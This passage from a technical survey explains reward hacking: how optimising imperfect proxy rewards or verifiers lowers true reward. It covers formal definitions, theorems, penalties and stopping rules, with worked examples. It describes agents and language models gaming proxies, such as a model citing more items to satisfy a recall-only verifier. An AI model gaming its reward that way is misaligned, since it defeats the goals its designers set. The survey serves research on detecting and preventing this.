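Systematic errors can also make a model worse than it was before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against a weakened verifier raised the proxy reward to 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a second verifier, which scored only recall, the model learned to cite more items and ended with a proxy reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692. A third verifier checked only for the right decision word, which nearly every answer contained, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. These declines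 are modest and come from a single task with 96 test items.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why more training may not repair such damage. The verifier gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, right or wrong, so maximising that reward does not push the model back towards the right answers.

### Recognising a dangerous proxy

A high correlation with the true goal does not show that a proxy is safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown them. The proxy underestimates this effect, but its correlation with the user's true satisfaction is 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system. The version with the highest proxy score has a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They do not treat the simulation as strong evidence about real systems, but they argue that this kind of feedback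 may be a common source of heavy-tailed errors.

A more useful test is to get true scores for some of the options the proxy rates highest, calculate each error, and average how far the errors above a threshold x exceed x. As x grows, this average excess shrinks for normal errors, stays constant for exponential ones, and grows in proportion to x for a power law. The designer should also check whether the largest errors belong to the worst options, because that pattern was disastrous in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, where a thinner tail made the outcome worse.

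Estimating the tail of the proxy alone takes less work, but the result is harder to interpret. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does this separately for each prompt and chooses answers more cautiously when the tail is heavy. It did better than fixed strategies on maths, multiple-choice and preference tests. But it scales the proxy's scores to between 0 and 1, and "heavy-tailed" in the paper means that many answers score close to the maximum. Such an estimate doesn't show whether a model is likely to produce the rare, enormous errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

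The most direct evidence comes from measuring the true score at several strengths of optimisation. If the true score levels off while the proxy keeps rising, further optimisation is wasted, and if it falls, optimising the proxy is already doing harm. The measurements have to come from the model being optimised, because its answers may contain errors that the base model almost never makes. For a verifier, the corresponding measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which a developer has to recheck as training changes the model's answers.

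## When an imperfect reward can be optimised safely

By measuring the true score during training, a designer can see when a proxy has started to do harm, but she would rather know in advance whether it can. One way to find out is to treat the proxy's error as random, as the tail conditions do. Another is to treat the true reward and the proxy as two fixed lists of numbers and work out how they must be related for optimisation to be safe. The strictest requirement is that no policy change that raises the proxy may lower the true reward, and almost no proxy meets it. Later work offers weaker guarantees that cover proxies people might use.

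### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises value under one and lowers it under the other. In symbols, the set of policies under consideration contains a π and a π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under the two rewards. The patrol robot with the faulty sensor is an example, because changing from going back and forth to staying in the lab raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

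The definition doesn't mention optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that training often ends at a suboptimal policy, and that behaviour can change suddenly as training improves the policy. They therefore want a guarantee that holds whatever path training takes.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed reward for each one it cleans. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen.

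| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Choice that the proxy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic, or bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen |

The table assumes that the robot never chooses at random. Under that assumption, a designer can apparently leave out a room or ignore small differences between rooms, provided that what she omits matters less than what she includes. The proxy in the top row, for example, ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both rewards. If the robot instead cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic when a coin lands heads, the true value rises to 1.5 and the proxy value falls to 0.5, so the pair is hackable once random choices are allowed.

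### Why random choice rules out safe proxies

Skalse and colleagues prove a result for every finite environment and any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, then either they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value.

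The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits.

1. Small adjustments to the action probabilities can move the point in every direction that the environment allows. An open set of policies therefore contains a patch of points with no gaps.
2. Value is the dot product of visits and rewards, so the points with equal value under a given reward form a flat surface. If the patch is two-dimensional, they form a straight line. Draw the equal-value line for each reward through the same point. If the lines cross, they divide the surrounding area into four sectors, and in one of these J₁ is higher than at the point while J₂ is lower. The pair is then hackable.
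3. The lines must therefore coincide, so the two rewards increase either in the same direction or in opposite directions. Opposite directions would make the pair hackable.
4. Because value is linear, this direction is the same everywhere. Two rewards that agree on the patch therefore agree on every policy in the set.

Step 1 needs a separate proof, because mixing two policies' action probabilities is not the same as mixing how often they visit each state. For example, in a long hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once to choose a direction ends up at one end, while an agent that tosses a coin before every step wanders around the middle.

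The proxy and the true reward need not be identical. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But any proxy that ranks two policies differently from the true reward, even by scoring them equally when the true reward does not, is either trivial or hackable.

The problem remains even if a designer considers only good policies, on the grounds that training is unlikely to produce bad ones. This is because the policies whose value is within some small margin of the best also contain an open set. So do the nearly deterministic policies, which usually take one particular action in each state.

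### When there are only finitely many policies

The proof requires a patch of policies with no gaps, which a finite set doesn't contain. Suppose the patrol robot can only switch off, go back and forth, or stay in the lab. A proxy that gives 1 for the lab, 1 for the yard and 0 for being off assigns these policies values of 1, 2 and 2, while their true values are 1, 10/3 and 2. The proxy never reverses a true preference, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification because it replaces some preferences with ties.

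An unhackable proxy can still be a poor one. Here it gives the robot no reason to visit the yard, so a robot that maximises it may stay in the lab and give its owner 2 instead of 10/3.

Skalse and colleagues also claim that every reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently, as long as the finite set contains two policies with different visits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this condition is too weak. If the set contains exactly two policies, a non-trivial proxy must rank them either correctly or in reverse. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visits do not all lie on one line.

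The original proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Along the way, at least one preference between policies must reverse, and it passes through a tie first. The reward at the first tie is the unhackable partner, provided that it doesn't make all policies tie. When the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, the first tie is between all of them. Skalse and colleagues missed this case because they counted only the rewards that give every policy a value of zero, although a reward that gives every policy the same non-zero value is just as useless.

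The correction is minor, since three policies are usually enough to meet the condition. The restriction to finite sets matters more. If the patrol robot can choose at random, it could switch off one time in ten when in the lab and otherwise go to the yard. That policy has a true value of 3.03 and a proxy value of 1.87, while staying in the lab is worth 2 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Reinforcement learning usually works with randomised policies, so the theorem about open sets normally applies.

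### Errors in a model of the environment

An agent can also have the right reward but be wrong about its environment. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned prediction of how the environment will respond to each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two such models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward.

The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply here because value is not linear in the transition probabilities. Changing one probability affects every later step. The new proof is instead based on how value changes as the agent adjusts its action probabilities. If some small adjustment raises value under one model and lowers it under the other, then the policy produced by that adjustment and the policy produced by its reverse form an exploitable pair.

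Suppose that no such adjustment exists anywhere in an open set. The value under each model is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The two models must then rank all policies identically. The same argument applies to two rewards, which gives another proof of the earlier theorem.

For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no general guarantee that there is an unexploitable model that ranks the policies differently. In its counterexample, one policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and a third falls between them however the environment behaves, so every world model ranks the three in the same order. This refutes the guarantee, but it doesn't support the paper's remark that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", because no two models in the example are exploitable.

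The paper's most practical result is about the size of the reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions, which is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. Then no pair of policies can have opposite rankings by more than

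h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

under both models. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 1 when h is 11, but about 50 when h is 100.

A simple case reaches this limit. An agent gets a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state where it gets nothing forever. One action is safe, and the other has a 1 per cent chance of causing a fall at each step. If the world model swaps the two actions, its predictions are off by at most one percentage point. But with h = 100, the agent expects 100 from the action it chooses and gets about 50.

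### A hackable pair that does no harm

A pair of rewards counts as hackable regardless of how much the true reward falls. Suppose a policy can divide its visits in any proportion among three states, where the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the proxy rewards are 2, 0.9 and 0.

| Shares of visits | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02, 0.98, 0 | 1.02 | 0.922 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

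Moving from the top row to the middle one raises the true value and lowers the proxy value, so the pair is hackable. Yet both rewards have the same best policy, which is to spend all the time in the first state, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true reward. Even if training stopped halfway, it would do little harm, because no change that raises the proxy can lower the true value by more than 0.1.

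Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is "arguably too strict". They are particularly concerned that it treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike. It counts a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find that policy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change. Simple policies with a low proxy value and a high true value are more worrying, because training may pass through them early and give the designer confidence in the proxy before the true reward falls.

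As remedies, they suggest that future work ignore reversals below some size and weight reversals by how likely they are to arise during training. The limit on reversals for world models follows the first suggestion.

Despite these cautions, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability, but the three-state example shows that a hackable reward can still be optimised safely. It is easier to accept their practical advice to train a policy with a learned reward in a controlled setting, and then validate the policy itself before deployment.

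### Comparison with a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. The definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the goal, since nobody would call it hacking if an agent trained on the opposite of the true reward did badly. It should also specify how bad the outcome has to be to count as hacking.

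The definitions of a proxy and of a hackable proxy both use a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy.

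Under a reference policy that visits each state equally often, the harmless proxy from the three-state example has a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward. Maximising the proxy raises the true value from 1 to 2, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense.

Whether an imperfect reward counts as safe to optimise can depend heavily on the reference policy. The patrol robot that maximises the faulty sensor's reward stays in the lab, which is worth 2 to its owner. The table compares this value with those of three reference policies.

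| Reference policy | Correlation of proxy and true reward | True value of reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off at once | 1 | 1 | Not hackable |
| From the lab, go to the yard 80% of the time and switch off 20% | 0.22 | 2.75 | Hackable |
| Go back and forth | −1 | 3.33 | Not a proxy |

Training on the sensor's reward would do the most damage in the bottom row, but the definition doesn't call this reward hacking because the sensor's reward was never a reasonable proxy for that behaviour. This exclusion is understandable, since an owner who compared the sensor's readings with her own judgment while the robot went back and forth would immediately see that they disagreed.

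*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition, which it describes as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It proves that the repaired reward is not hackable by this definition, because the policy that maximises that reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

### The bound and its proof

Laidlaw and colleagues also give a guarantee for policies that don't fully maximise the proxy. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, taken over the reference policy's visits. Then

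true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. For each state and action, the new policy's share of visits is divided by the reference policy's share, and χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If the new policy does something that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

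The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. After scaling all three to a standard deviation of 1, the proxy is r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times the remainder. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a dot product can be, caps the gain in the remainder at √χ². Subtracting the most the remainder could have contributed to the proxy's gain leaves a minimum for the true gain.

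In the three-state example, moving all visits to the first state gives χ² = 2. The bound guarantees a true value of at least 1.97, and the actual value is 2. For the patrol robot with a correlation of 0.22, the bound guarantees only 1.13 for staying in the lab, far below the reference policy's 2.75, so it correctly gives the owner no reason to let the robot maximise its sensor reading.

This result suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a stronger penalty when the correlation r is weaker. Maximising this objective doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the best policy under it may be the reference policy itself. But if a designer knows r and finds a policy that makes the right-hand side of the bound positive, she can be sure that its true reward is higher than the reference policy's.

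Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence instead. In the earlier power-law example, the KL penalty fell almost to zero as the errors the policy exploited became rarer and larger, while χ² rose from about ten thousand to about a million.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for penalising changes in visits rather than changes in the choice of action at each step, because small changes in action can add up. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of taking an irreversible action at each step has a 63 per cent chance of having taken it by step 100. They prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities alone fail to give a general lower bound on the true gain. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

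### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on five tasks whose proxy rewards had known faults. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. Autonomous cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still.

In the other tasks, the proxy for pandemic policy left out political consequences, and the proxy for insulin treatment put the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A chatbot was trained on a small reward model, while a larger one supplied the true scores. A tomato-watering robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered.

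The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
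| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training lowered the true reward below the reference policy's in every task, although the proxy correlated with the true reward at the start. This supports the definition, because all five of these familiar failures count as reward hacking under it.

The evidence for the new penalty is strongest for insulin, where a penalty on actions produced no gain and a penalty on visits recovered most of the possible gain. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. In the pandemic task, each penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

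The comparison also makes every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that worked best under the true reward, which a designer with only the proxy could not identify. But they also find that χ² penalties and penalties on visits work over a wider range of strengths, so a designer would have a better chance of choosing a reasonable one.

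### The angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure the difference between a proxy and the true reward without a reference policy. They again represent each policy as a point determined by its visits. In a finite environment these points fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. The patrol robot's polytope is a triangle with corners at "switch off", "back and forth" and "stay in the lab".

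Each reward defines a direction in this space, and maximising the reward means going as far as possible in that direction. The angle between the two directions shows how much the rewards disagree, and it is zero when they rank all policies identically. To calculate it, one first removes any part of each reward that can't affect how policies compare. With three states whose visits always add up to the same total, this means subtracting each list's average from its entries. The angle is about 3 degrees for the harmless proxy and about 55 degrees for the faulty sensor.

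The true reward can rise and then fall because of the polytope's shape. Suppose the robot at first chooses at random among its three options whenever it is in the lab, and training then changes its visits in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point on the path | Visits to lab, yard, off | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 1.33, 0.22, 0.44 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
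| Reach the edge of the triangle | 1.65, 0.35, 0 | 7.65 | 2.70 |
| Stay in the lab | 2, 0, 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |

At first, the robot can move straight in the direction of the proxy. The true value must rise along this stretch, because the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees. The robot is spending less time switched off, which is good under both rewards. Once it never switches off, it has reached an edge and can't continue in the same direction. It can then raise the proxy only by following the edge towards the lab, which means giving up visits to the yard.

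Whether the true reward falls when the path turns at a boundary depends on the angle between the rewards and on how sharply the path turns. In larger environments the path meets many boundaries, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy never rises faster after a turn than before it. The path therefore points further and further from the proxy's direction, so a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

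To find out how often this happens, they generated several kinds of small environment, including grids, cliffs, trees and environments with random transition rules. In each one they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy harder by making the agent act less randomly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases.

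The effect was absent in about four fifths of cases, though Karwowski and colleagues describe it as pervasive. They generated proxies by blending the goal with random numbers, which is not how designers choose them, so 19.3 per cent doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. The experiment does show that the effect can occur without an adversary or heavy-tailed errors, since it appeared in small environments with bounded rewards.

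### Stopping before the true reward can fall

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most θ degrees away from the proxy, but not in which direction. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the next step of training. Some reward within θ degrees of the proxy is then φ + θ degrees away from that step. If φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, the step would lower that reward, which could be the true one, so the designer should stop before taking it.

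For the patrol robot, φ is 0 until the path reaches the edge and about 76 degrees afterwards. With θ = 55 degrees, the rule stops the robot at the edge, where the true value is 2.70, the highest on the path but below the 3.33 from going back and forth. The robot would continue along the edge only if the designer knew that θ was 14 degrees or less.

Because φ never decreases along the path of fastest improvement, once a step is unsafe, every later step is too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule therefore picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case value. The pseudocode in their October 2023 version reverses the inequality, but the corollary has it right. They also derive an objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case value among all policies, not just those on the path.

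This caution can sacrifice true reward. Suppose the patrol robot's owner valued the lab at 4 and the yard at 1. The angle to the sensor's reward would be about 32 degrees, so the rule would still stop at the edge, where the true value would be 6.95. Continuing to the lab would have given her 8. The rule accounts for how far the true reward might be from the proxy, but not for the direction in which it differs.

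When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to their generated environments, it prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest with random transition rules, where half of the runs lost almost nothing, and largest on the cliffs. The loss also tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. They recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

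A designer also has to estimate the angle θ, which is harder than estimating the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use. She can estimate the correlation by asking people to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The angle depends on every state and action, including those that ordinary behaviour never reaches, where people have had the least chance to check the proxy. If her value for θ is too small, the rule may let the true reward fall as far as it would have without the rule.
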